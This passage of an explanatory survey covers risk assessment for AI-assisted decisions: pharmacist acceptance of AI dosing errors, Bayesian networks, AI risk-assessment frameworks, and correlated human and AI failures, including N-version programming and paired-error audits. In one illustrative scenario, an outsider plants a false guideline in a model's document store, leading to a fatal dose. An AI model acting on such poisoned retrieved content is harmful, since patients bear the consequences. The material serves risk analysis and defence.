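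Direct evidence for this difference is thin. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* argues that plausible but wrong recommendations, such as a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who needs to return in three, can pass initial scrutiny. But the study behind it mostly captured obvious discrepancies, so it did not measure how often doctors miss subtle ones. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI highlight people near railway tracks. Their ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see. This suggests that people notice when an error is obvious, but the experiments measured ratings, not whether participants would have caught the errors.

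*For the record*, a review of systems that draft clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

A plausible error can be easy to catch if the reviewer already knows the facts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a draft note recording a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in.

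However, random faults do not always produce garbled output. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, bit flips caused faulty reasoning at lower rates and nonsense only at higher ones. For code, the change came above one flipped bit per billion. Protected data-centre memory typically has no more than one per 100 billion, according to the paper. Bit flips in a hospital's system may therefore produce mostly plausible errors, although dropped connections and some software bugs leave clearer signs.

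The pharmacist sees only the output, so her acceptance rate depends on how it looks, not on what caused it. The example's 10% acceptance rate for fault errors would be right if, say, 80% of them were garbled and she accepted 5% of those, while the other 20% were plausible and she accepted 30%, as she does with capability errors. If all the fault errors were plausible, the system failure rate would rise from 1.775% to 1.975%.

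### The data each term needs

| Term | Value in the example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability errors | 4% | The model's advice and the right dose for a representative sample of cases, with replays to rule out faults |
| Fault errors | 1% | Fault logs, and replays that show the model would otherwise have been right |
| Acceptance of capability errors | 30% | The pharmacist's final decisions on these errors |
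| Acceptance of fault errors | 10% | The pharmacist's final decisions on real faulty outputs or realistic copies |
| Spoiled right advice | 0.5% | The pharmacist's final decisions when the advice was right |

Fault-injection studies can supply only part of the second row, because they do not measure how often faults occur in service.

Suppose the hospital establishes the right dose for 10,000 recommendations and finds exactly the rates in the example. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate of capability errors is about 26% to 35%, which puts the capability term between 1.0% and 1.4% of all cases. The interval for fault errors is wider in relative terms, about 5% to 18%, but the fault term is still at most 0.18% of all cases. The hospital should therefore put most of its effort into measuring how often capability errors are accepted.

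Missing outcomes can bias the estimate even in a large sample. The hospital knows about every error the pharmacist corrected, but it may never learn of some that she accepted. If it discovers only half of the accepted capability errors, it will count 600 accepted and 2,800 corrected errors and estimate an acceptance rate of 18% instead of 30%. To avoid this bias, the hospital could check a random sample of approved doses or add test cases with known errors to the pharmacist's normal work. Alberdi and colleagues suggest adding such cases for another purpose, to remind readers of the kinds of errors their tool makes.

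Researchers often choose difficult cases to see more errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right, but produced no significant gain on those it got wrong. Having 76 wrong answers makes it possible to estimate the effect of help when the AI is wrong, but people may accept the AI's answers at a different rate on easy questions. The mammography trial had a similar problem because a third of its patients had cancer, compared with less than 1% of the women in a screening programme.

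The hospital also has to remeasure the acceptance rates whenever the model changes. Suppose a new version cuts capability errors from 4,000 to 2,000 per 100,000, but the pharmacist used to correct all 2,000 of the errors that disappear. She still accepts 1,200, so her acceptance rate doubles to 60% even though she works as before. She also changes 10 of the 2,000 additional right recommendations to wrong doses. The total rises from 1,775 wrong doses to 1,785, whereas a forecast based on the old 30% rate would have been 1,185.

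*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and a separate safety monitor could brake to prevent a crash. The researchers recorded crashes at successive stages of the network's training, then replayed them with the monitor switched on to see how many it prevented. After further training, the monitor sometimes prevented a smaller share of the remaining crashes. In some cases the network drove more safely on its own, but the car with its monitor became less safe.

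## Full risk assessments of AI systems and the numbers they rest on

A hospital that checks 10,000 dose recommendations can measure most of the rates in its calculation. Assessors of a chemical plant or a new AI system seldom have such a count and must combine handbook figures, test results and opinion. Three published methods do this in different ways. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) joins equipment failures and operator errors in a Bayesian network. (The bit-flip study by Wen, Ma and colleagues is separate.) *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces scenarios from a feature of an AI system to harm in society. Srivastava and Sah reduce the assessment to the three factors of their formula for expected loss.

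| | Wen | Wisakanto and colleagues | Srivastava and Sah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One industrial process | One general-purpose AI system | Any automated decision |
| Where people come in | Conditions that make operators err | Steps in a scenario | The chance that a failure leads to harm |
| Result | Probability of an accident | Risk level from 0 to 9 | Expected loss per decision |

### How a Bayesian network works

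A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which each node is an event and each arrow runs from one event to another whose probability depends on it. The events with arrows into a node are its *parents*. Each node has a *conditional probability table*, which gives its probability for every combination of its parents. Multiplying the right entry from each table gives the probability of any complete outcome:

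P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

Suppose a plant has an automatic controller with an operator as backup, and a power cut can disable both. The power is out on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs them. Without power, the controller fails with probability 0.5 and the operator, whose screens are dark, with probability 0.4. With power, the figures are 0.02 and 0.05. If the two failures are independent once the state of the power is known, the probability that both occur is

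0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0030.

Overall, the controller fails on 2.48% of occasions and the operator on 5.35%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, less than half the true rate at which both fail.

An engineer can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If both the controller and the operator have failed, the probability that the power was out is 0.0020 / 0.0030, or about 67%, compared with 1% before the failures were known.

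However, in a Bayesian network, a node with *k* yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2^k rows, and someone has to fill in each row. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent feedback between its parts.

### A network for a pressure vessel

Wen applies the method to a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure rose too far. "AI" in this paper means the plant's conventional control equipment, not machine learning. A pressure deviation leads to an accident only if all four layers of protection fail: the control system, an operator who responds to alarms, an automatic safety system and a manual shutdown.

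For equipment, the network includes failures of sensors, actuators such as valves, and the logic that decides what to do, along with wider problems such as lost power or a broken network connection. For people, it includes 15 of the 20 performance-influencing factors in the NRC's IDHEAS methods. If all 15 were parents of a single node, that node's table would need 32,768 rows. Wen sorts them into four groups: environment, system, personnel and task. With one node for each group and another to combine the groups, 92 rows would be enough.

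The equipment figures come from expert judgement and OREDA, a handbook of reliability data for offshore equipment. The human error probabilities come from the IDHEAS-DATA database, but Wen uses its figures for individual factors without doing the full IDHEAS calculation. Most inputs have a lower and an upper limit. The range is 10.5% to 21.5% for a sensor failure and 5.6% to 35% for an error due to time pressure and stress.

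Experts also supplied the conditional probability tables, which can affect the results as much as the data. In the one table Wen prints as an example, the probability of an error is 2.1% with noise alone, 10% with heat alone and 100% with both. If noise and heat caused errors independently, the probability with both would be 1 − 0.979 × 0.9, or about 12%.

The network gives an accident probability of 7.6 in a million with every input at its lower limit and 110 in a million with every input at its upper limit. Multiplying standard failure probabilities for the four layers gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. The network's estimates are 76 to 1,100 times as high, but the two calculations use different inputs, so the gap does not measure the effect of dependence between the layers.

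In Wen's results, the share of cases that reach the last layer, the manual shutdown, falls from 0.29% to 0.13% when every input is moved to its upper limit. This is hard to explain, because the share should rise. There may be a mistake in the tables or in the printed figures.

Wen concludes that operators do much to compensate for equipment failures. This conclusion rests partly on a comparison with a fault tree for the same vessel without operators, which gave an accident probability of 815 in a million. The component figures behind that tree appear to be wrong. A part with a constant failure rate λ fails within time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λt), but the "failure probabilities" Wen lists equal e^(−λt), which is the probability that the part survives the year. As a result, the pressure control valve, which has the highest failure rate in the list, is given the lowest failure probability,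 about 2 in a million. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the operators help.

### From hazard to risk level

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework for general-purpose AI systems, whose possible harms are too varied for one diagram. Assessors work through a list of hazards and write a scenario for each serious one. Suppose the hospital's dose model looks up guidelines in a store of documents that outsiders can add to. An assessment might go as follows, with made-up probabilities:

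1. The assessors record which version of the system they are assessing and choose a period, here one year.
2. They go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. The model's ability to take in outside documents stands out.
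3. They write out a chain of events, working forward from the system or backward from the harm. Someone plants a false guideline, the model uses it, and the pharmacist approves a fatal dose.
4. They choose a severity level from 1 to 6. Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and level 6 at 500 million deaths. One death puts this scenario at level 1.
5. They estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. If these are 2%, 30% and 10%, the scenario has a probability of 0.0006. That is likelihood level 5, which covers the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.
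6. A fixed table converts severity 1 and likelihood 5 into a risk level of 2 on a scale from 0 to 9.

Assessors must write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. The 30% in this example might come from a test in which people tried to fool the model. Wisakanto and colleagues would treat such a result as partial evidence, because the test conditions may differ from those of a real attack.

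When a team does the assessment, its members make separate estimates, then compare their reasons if they disagree widely. The team uses the highest estimate that remains after this discussion. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it makes the likelihood levels cautious judgements rather than best guesses.

The overall score can still be too low because it is the highest risk level of any single scenario. Suppose a system has 50 independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 20 people. Each has a risk level of 3, so the system gets a 3. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 2.5%, which would be a 5 in the same table. A separate chart shows how many scenarios fall in each cell, so a careful reader could spot the problem. The likelihood scale also has no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

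The framework is broader than a model of wrong decisions because it includes harm from things an AI system does well, such as helping a criminal plan an attack, as well as from its errors. It gives less detail on the people who review the system's output, and treats their performance as one more probability in the chain. The hospital would have to measure the pharmacist's acceptance rate separately.

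### The three-factor formula

Srivastava and Sah calculate the average loss per decision by multiplying the probability that the AI system fails, P(F), by the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, P(H | F, A), and by the average loss when harm occurs, E[S | H]. The level of automation, A, runs from 0 to 1. It is the highest of three scores, which measure who decides (0 if a person does, 0.5 if a person approves, 1 if the system does), how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people detect failures.

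If every failed output that someone acts on does harm, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failed output is acted on. The formula's main attraction is that an organisation can measure this probability from its logs.

One of the paper's examples is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. Its AI system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. With little oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, so the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275,000 a month. Human review lowers the share of failures that cause harm to 15% and the expected loss to $225,000. If the review costs $100,000, the lender saves a net $950,000.

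As in the clinic's case, the formula leaves out reviewers who overrule correct decisions, because its proof sets the harm from correct outputs to zero. Without that assumption, the formula is

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F] + P(not F) × P(H | not F, A) × E[S | H, not F].

Suppose the lender's reviewers reverse 2% of the 970 correct decisions, the same rate at which the clinic's radiologist rejects correct outputs. If each reversal also costs $50,000, the second term adds $970,000, and the lender ends up $20,000 a month worse off than without review. Refusing a good applicant may cost far less than $50,000, but the lender can't tell whether the review is worthwhile without the second term.

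The formula also assumes that P(F) is the same at every level of automation. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge several ways this could be false. A firm may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or high automation may discourage testing. A system that handles more decisions may also meet more unusual cases. If the lender automates only simple applications and leaves the rest to its staff, the AI system will fail less often because its cases are easier. Replacing P(F) with P(F | A) corrects the formula, but the lender then needs a failure rate for each level of automation and can no longer treat testing and oversight as separate ways to reduce the loss.

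### Why one loss cannot give a failure rate

At the trading firm Knight Capital, new software with a configuration error reactivated old code, which traded automatically until staff stopped it. Srivastava and Sah enter the firm's loss into the formula as

$440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million,

which gives P(F) ≈ 0.98 for each installation of new software.

The left side is the loss from one installation that went badly. It should be the *average* loss over many installations, including those that went well. If one installation in 1,000 failed this way and lost $440 million, the average loss would be about $440,000.

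The other two numbers are stand-ins. The 0.9 is Knight's automation score, not a measured probability of harm, and by the paper's scoring rule a system that trades without approval should score 1. The $500 million is an estimate of the most the firm could have lost, not the average loss when harm occurs. Using the only observed loss, $440 million, as the severity gives a P(F) of 1.11, which is impossible for a probability.

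Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many installations there were as well as how many failed. One failure in one installation gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100%, while one failure in 100 gives roughly 0.03% to 5.4%. Both intervals assume that the researcher chose which installations to study without knowing how they turned out. Knight is famous because of its loss, so it would be available as an example whether such failures were common or very rare.

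The mistake affects the comparison of remedies. In the example, better testing reduces the expected loss by 90%, but only because P(F) starts at 0.98 and falls to 0.1. Stronger oversight lowers the chance of harm from 0.9 to 0.15, which reduces the expected loss by 83% whatever P(F) is. The 0.15 is an assumption too. That oversight includes a switch to halt trading within five minutes, which would mostly reduce the size of the harm rather than its likelihood. If Knight lost money at an even rate over the 45 minutes, the first five would have cost it about $49 million. Average severity therefore also depends on automation, a possibility that Srivastava and Sah leave for future research.

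### Ranges, experts and updating

A single figure such as 0.98 doesn't show how uncertain it is. Murray and colleagues use ranges throughout their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Experts estimate each quantity on their own, then discuss their answers and estimate again. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the probability that the true value lies between those two. A computer fits a distribution to each answer, then repeatedly draws a value from every distribution and calculates the risk. This procedure, called *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a range of results.

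The width of that range depends on whether the estimates tend to be wrong together. Suppose a scenario has three steps, and the experts are 90% sure that each has a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. Multiplying the three low values gives 0.000125, and multiplying the three high values gives 0.008, 64 times as much. If the errors are independent, all three estimates will rarely be too low at once, and the 90% range for the product is only about 0.0003 to 0.0033 (assuming lognormal distributions). If all three estimates rest on the same mistaken belief about what an AI model can do, the wider range is more realistic. Wen's two runs, one with all inputs low and one with all inputs high, resemble the wider range.

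Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, because 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45. Murray and colleagues partly account for the links by drawing all the values in each simulation from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages. If a few huge losses make up most of the damage, the method probably underestimates the risk.

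To test expert judgment, Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the expert was paying attention and could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine estimates were accurate. Because experts are scarce, the team also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely followed those of one of the two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to estimate the risks of language models is partly circular.

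New incidents can correct an expert's estimate. One common method treats the estimate as if it came from past cases. Suppose an expert puts the failure rate of software installations at 1% and is as confident as if she had seen 1 failure in 100. If the next installation fails, the estimate becomes 2/101, or about 2%. If she were only as confident as if she had seen 10 installations, the same failure would raise the estimate to 1.1/11, or 10%. Either figure is a more sensible response to a loss like Knight's than 98%. Successful installations lower the estimate, so a firm has to record those as well.

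Jackson and colleagues based their report on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts. Participants generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, in addition to any scheduled ones. Plausible triggers include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, and the discovery that one of the risk model's assumptions no longer holds.

### Events that have never happened

Some critics doubt that anyone can divide an accident into separate causes, which a later section discusses. The most obvious objection to the numbers themselves is that nobody can check a predicted rate of catastrophes against a record that contains none.

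Assessors usually respond by breaking the catastrophe into steps that people can observe, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did for core melts. Researchers can test whether novices complete a hacking task more often with an AI model than without one, then compare the result with the risk model's estimate for that step. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation. It does not test the links between steps or reveal scenarios that the assessors never thought of. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods therefore produce lower bounds on the total risk. A company can use a lower bound to help decide which danger to tackle first, but not to show that a system is safe enough to release.

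Wisakanto and colleagues reply that a rough estimate is often enough. If an event could kill millions of people, even a probability well below 1% may justify precautions, and a more precise figure would not change the decision. This is convincing when every probability in the plausible range would strongly justify action, but a rough estimate does not help a regulator decide whether a system meets a limit that falls inside that range.

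Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the remedies in the same order, which makes the ranking more credible. The rankings could also match because both models contain the same mistake, so a match is stronger evidence when the models' assumptions differ more.

For more ordinary failures, better records would help. Srivastava and Sah estimate that a proper test of how automation affects harm would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation. It would also need the number of systems in use, including those that caused no incident. Public databases tend to collect conspicuous failures, so counting their entries does not give an incident rate.

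### Software that does not wear out

Engineers can estimate how often valves fail per year of use because valves corrode, but a program does not decay, and it is no more dangerous on its thousandth day than on its first if nothing around it changes. The clinic avoids the problem of estimating a program's failures over time by counting them per case instead of per hour.

In a harder version of the objection, Wisakanto and colleagues argue that engineers can calculate a power grid's reliability from the known failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing the network, and an advanced system may fail in ways its designers never considered, so an old failure rate may no longer apply.

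Frequent updates limit how low an error rate users can demonstrate, even with a perfect record. If a clinic reads 1,000 scans a month and gets a new model every two months, it never collects more than 2,000 cases on one version. By the 3/n rule, two months without an error would put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.15%. The clinic can use results from the old version as a starting estimate for the new one, but it should give them less weight the more the model has changed. It can also test each new version on a fixed set of old scans before using it on patients.

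### Attackers who choose the cases

An error rate holds only for a particular mix of cases, and an attacker can choose the cases. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, an attacker who finds that request can send it repeatedly, so the error rate is a very poor measure of the danger.

Murray and colleagues respond by modelling the attackers as well. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 10 attackers make 20 attempts each and 1% succeed, there are 2 successful attacks a year. If AI doubles the success rate, there are 4. But a higher success rate may attract more attackers, and if their number doubles too, there are 8. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not yet include this effect of the success rate on the number of attackers.

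Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models describe one likely attack against a fixed defence, while both sides change their methods from month to month. Researchers could simulate this interaction directly, but that requires many more parameters, most of them uncertain. Otherwise they have to revise the models often, and workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to do so.

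Another response is to rely less on probabilities for the worst outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs the same combination, but that firm guarantees are hard to obtain because current models are opaque. An organisation can sometimes put the guarantee outside the model. The hospital, for instance, could program its dispensing software to refuse any dose above a fixed maximum for each drug. If that software works and the attacker cannot change it, the limit holds whatever false guideline the model has read. The software would still allow a wrong dose below the maximum, so the hospital also needs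 its estimates of how often the model errs and how often the pharmacist notices.

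## Why people and models fail together

A hospital may know how often its model errs and how often its pharmacist errs, and still misjudge how often both err on the same case. Multiplying the two rates gives that joint rate only if the failures are independent. They may not be, even when neither has access to the other's answer, because some cases are hard for both and a single fault can disable both.

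### Shared difficulty

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that using an imperfect AI system as a second check for hazards can make a laboratory much safer. In one example, a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. Radpour multiplies the two rates and concludes that both miss only 6%. This assumes that the researcher acts on every hazard the AI finds and that the two miss hazards independently.

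Suppose instead that a fifth of the hazards are hard to spot, for the researcher and the AI alike:

| | Hard hazards | Easy hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Researcher misses | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| AI misses | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Both miss | 0.54 | 0.015 | 0.12 |

The overall miss rates are the same as Radpour's, but 12% of hazards are now missed by both the researcher and the AI, twice the 6% expected from multiplying the rates. The AI is still useful, since the researcher alone would miss 20%, but it prevents 8 misses per 100 hazards instead of the 14 expected from Radpour's calculation.

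To write this as a formula, let h(x) be the probability that the human misses case x, and a(x) the probability that the AI misses it. Then

P(both miss) = average of h × average of a + covariance of h and a.

The *covariance* measures whether the two probabilities tend to be high on the same cases. It is calculated by subtracting each probability's average from its value in each case, multiplying the two differences, and averaging the products. On hard hazards, the researcher's miss rate is 0.40 above average and the AI's is 0.60 above, which gives 0.24. On easy hazards, the rates are 0.10 and 0.15 below average, which gives 0.015. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.06. Adding this to the product of the averages, which is also 0.06, gives 0.12.

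Strigini and colleagues use this formula for a mammogram reader and a detection tool. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI systems that check software written by other AI systems. Ghanem notes that the covariance cannot be negative if both probabilities rise with the same underlying difficulty. It can be negative if the AI does well on the cases where people do badly. If the AI missed 10% of the hazards that are hard for the researcher and 35% of the others, it would still miss 30% overall, but only 4% of hazards would be missed by both. A laboratory might therefore do better with this AI than with a more accurate one that misses the same hazards as its staff.

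### Independence within a case

The example still assumes that the researcher's and the AI's misses are independent *within a case* (or within a class of equally hard cases), though not overall. Among hard hazards, the researcher misses 60% whether or not the AI has missed them, so knowing the AI's result doesn't help predict the researcher's. Their misses are also independent among easy hazards.

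The dependence appears when nobody knows in advance which hazards are hard. A miss by the AI is then evidence that the hazard is hard, as with the clear and faint cancers in the mammography example. When the AI misses a hazard, the researcher's chance of missing it too is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40, double the usual 0.20.

Having the researcher and the AI work separately makes their errors independent within a case at best. Sorting cases by difficulty helps an analyst estimate the dependence that arises across cases, but some cases labelled "hard" are probably harder than others, so some covariance remains within that class. Counting how often both fail on the same cases is safer.

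### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals in Sweden.

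Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

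Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the one million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. The expected number of inputs on which three or more failed together was less than one, but there were 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of the two. This caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37. But a shared mistake did not always lead to shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding.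 This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same input only eight times.

### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independence should not be expected. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

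P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, programs written by people who have never met will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 instead of 0.25. Although neither coin affects the other, their results are correlated because they share the condition.

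A difference of 0.01 can be enormous when failures are rare. In another of their examples, the average program fails on one input in 5,000. On about 99% of the inputs, no programmer fails, and on the hardest ones, 10% do. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with these differences in difficulty, it takes 17. Voting can even increase failures on inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, because each additional program makes a wrong majority more likely.

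This formula contains a variance because both programmers come from the same population, and a variance is never negative. A person and an AI model come from different populations, so the variance is replaced by the covariance of their two miss rates, which can be negative. In principle, an AI check could therefore catch more of a person's mistakes than it would if the two failed independently, but a second reviewer chosen at random from the same profession could not.

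### The dispute and a repeat with AI

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students blamed the 1986 result on casual programming and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own later study had found few identical ones.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment at Los Angeles, though that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They also pointed out that the later study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are in quite different parts of the programs. The strongest evidence in the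 reply is a NASA study of 20 programs, whose authors used a development method close to the critics' own and also rejected independence.

Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming on one small problem, using student programmers. They concluded that it may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently. They did not claim that it was useless, so their conclusion was narrower than the dispute suggests.

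In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used the original specification and combined five coding tools with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

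The most common mistake was again geometrical. Where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Writing the programs in different languages did little to prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

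Majority voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, and groups of three failed on 131. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed on about 0.3. A company that used three AI-written programs could reasonably expect some improvement, but multiplying failure rates would greatly overstate it. The experiment covers a single specification, with one program for each combination of tool, model and language, so the ratios may be quite different for other tasks.

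### Do people and AI find the same cases hard?

Some screening mammograms appear to be hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. This fits the trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed, in which even unaided readers did much worse on the cancers that the tool missed.

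Zöller and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with language models on the same 2,133 vignettes, short written descriptions of patients. According to Amoei and colleagues, the physicians' errors differed from the models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. A hospital that wants a second check on a language model should therefore expect more from a physician than from another model of similar accuracy. However, this result is only comparative and does not show that physicians and models err independently.

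Physicians and models could plausibly fail on the same patients or on different ones. Physicians report more errors when they are tired, and they give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Language models invent references, and their accuracy can change with the order of the clinical facts. These weaknesses need not affect the same patients. But models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may also learn the habits of thought that mislead physicians. Even a weakness they appear to share may affect different patients. Both can fix on a first impression, for example, but a model's first impression may depend on the order of the facts in its prompt.

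If people and models find different cases hard, a hospital can reduce errors by dividing the cases between them. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied an algorithm that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on about 4%. Giving some photographs to the algorithm and the rest to doctors reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and far more errors than average on a small group that doctors could take over. The division also let more doctors examine each remaining photograph, so differences in difficulty explain only part of the improvement.

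### The paired-error audit

Separate accuracy studies cannot show how often clinicians and a model are wrong on the same cases. If clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model on 7.5%, both could be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 7.5% of cases. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital run a *paired-error audit* before it adopts a language model. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, then scores both against a reference standard chosen in advance.

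Their made-up example has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong on 95 of the 1,000 cases and the model on 75. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about 7. In the audit, both are wrong on 15 cases, or 1.5%, which is 2.1 times the expected number.

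The shared errors matter most because they are the least likely to be noticed. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending a case to a second clinician whenever the first clinician and the model disagree. That would cover the 80 cases on which only the clinician was wrong and the 60 on which only the model was. It would not cover cases on which both made the same mistake, because they would agree.

The number of cases needed depends on what the hospital wants to show. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, which here is 0.855% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for the observed 1.5% is 0.9% to 2.5%, entirely above that limit, so 1,000 cases are enough to reject this model.

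Showing that a model is good enough takes far more data. A model passes only if the whole confidence interval is below the limit, which with 1,000 cases means the audit can find at most two shared errors. A clinician and a model whose errors were independent would make about seven shared errors, so they would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They would need about 40,000 cases for a 90% chance of passing.

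Few hospitals could establish the right answer for 40,000 cases. A hospital could choose a looser limit, which needs fewer cases but allows more overlap, or use the model only for kinds of patients where the overlap is small. Amoei and colleagues also want a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm, which makes the shortage of data worse. If such an outcome occurs in 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 will contain only about ten.

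The result also applies only to the audited case mix and model version. In the laboratory example, the researcher and the AI miss twice as many hazards together as they would if their errors were independent. If half of the hazards were hard instead of a fifth, this ratio would fall to 1.5, although both would miss the same 28% of hazards. A hospital should therefore look at the rate of shared errors as well as the ratio.

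Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table, based on its own cases, for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model. They recommend a second audit in which clinicians use the model, because errors that were independent may become shared once clinicians start deferring to its answers.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

A joint failure can also come from a single event unrelated to how hard the case is, such as the power cut at the plant, which affected both the automatic controller and the operator. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

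Reliability engineers often describe such *common-cause failures* with a *beta factor*, written β. This is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner. If two similar components each fail with probability p, then

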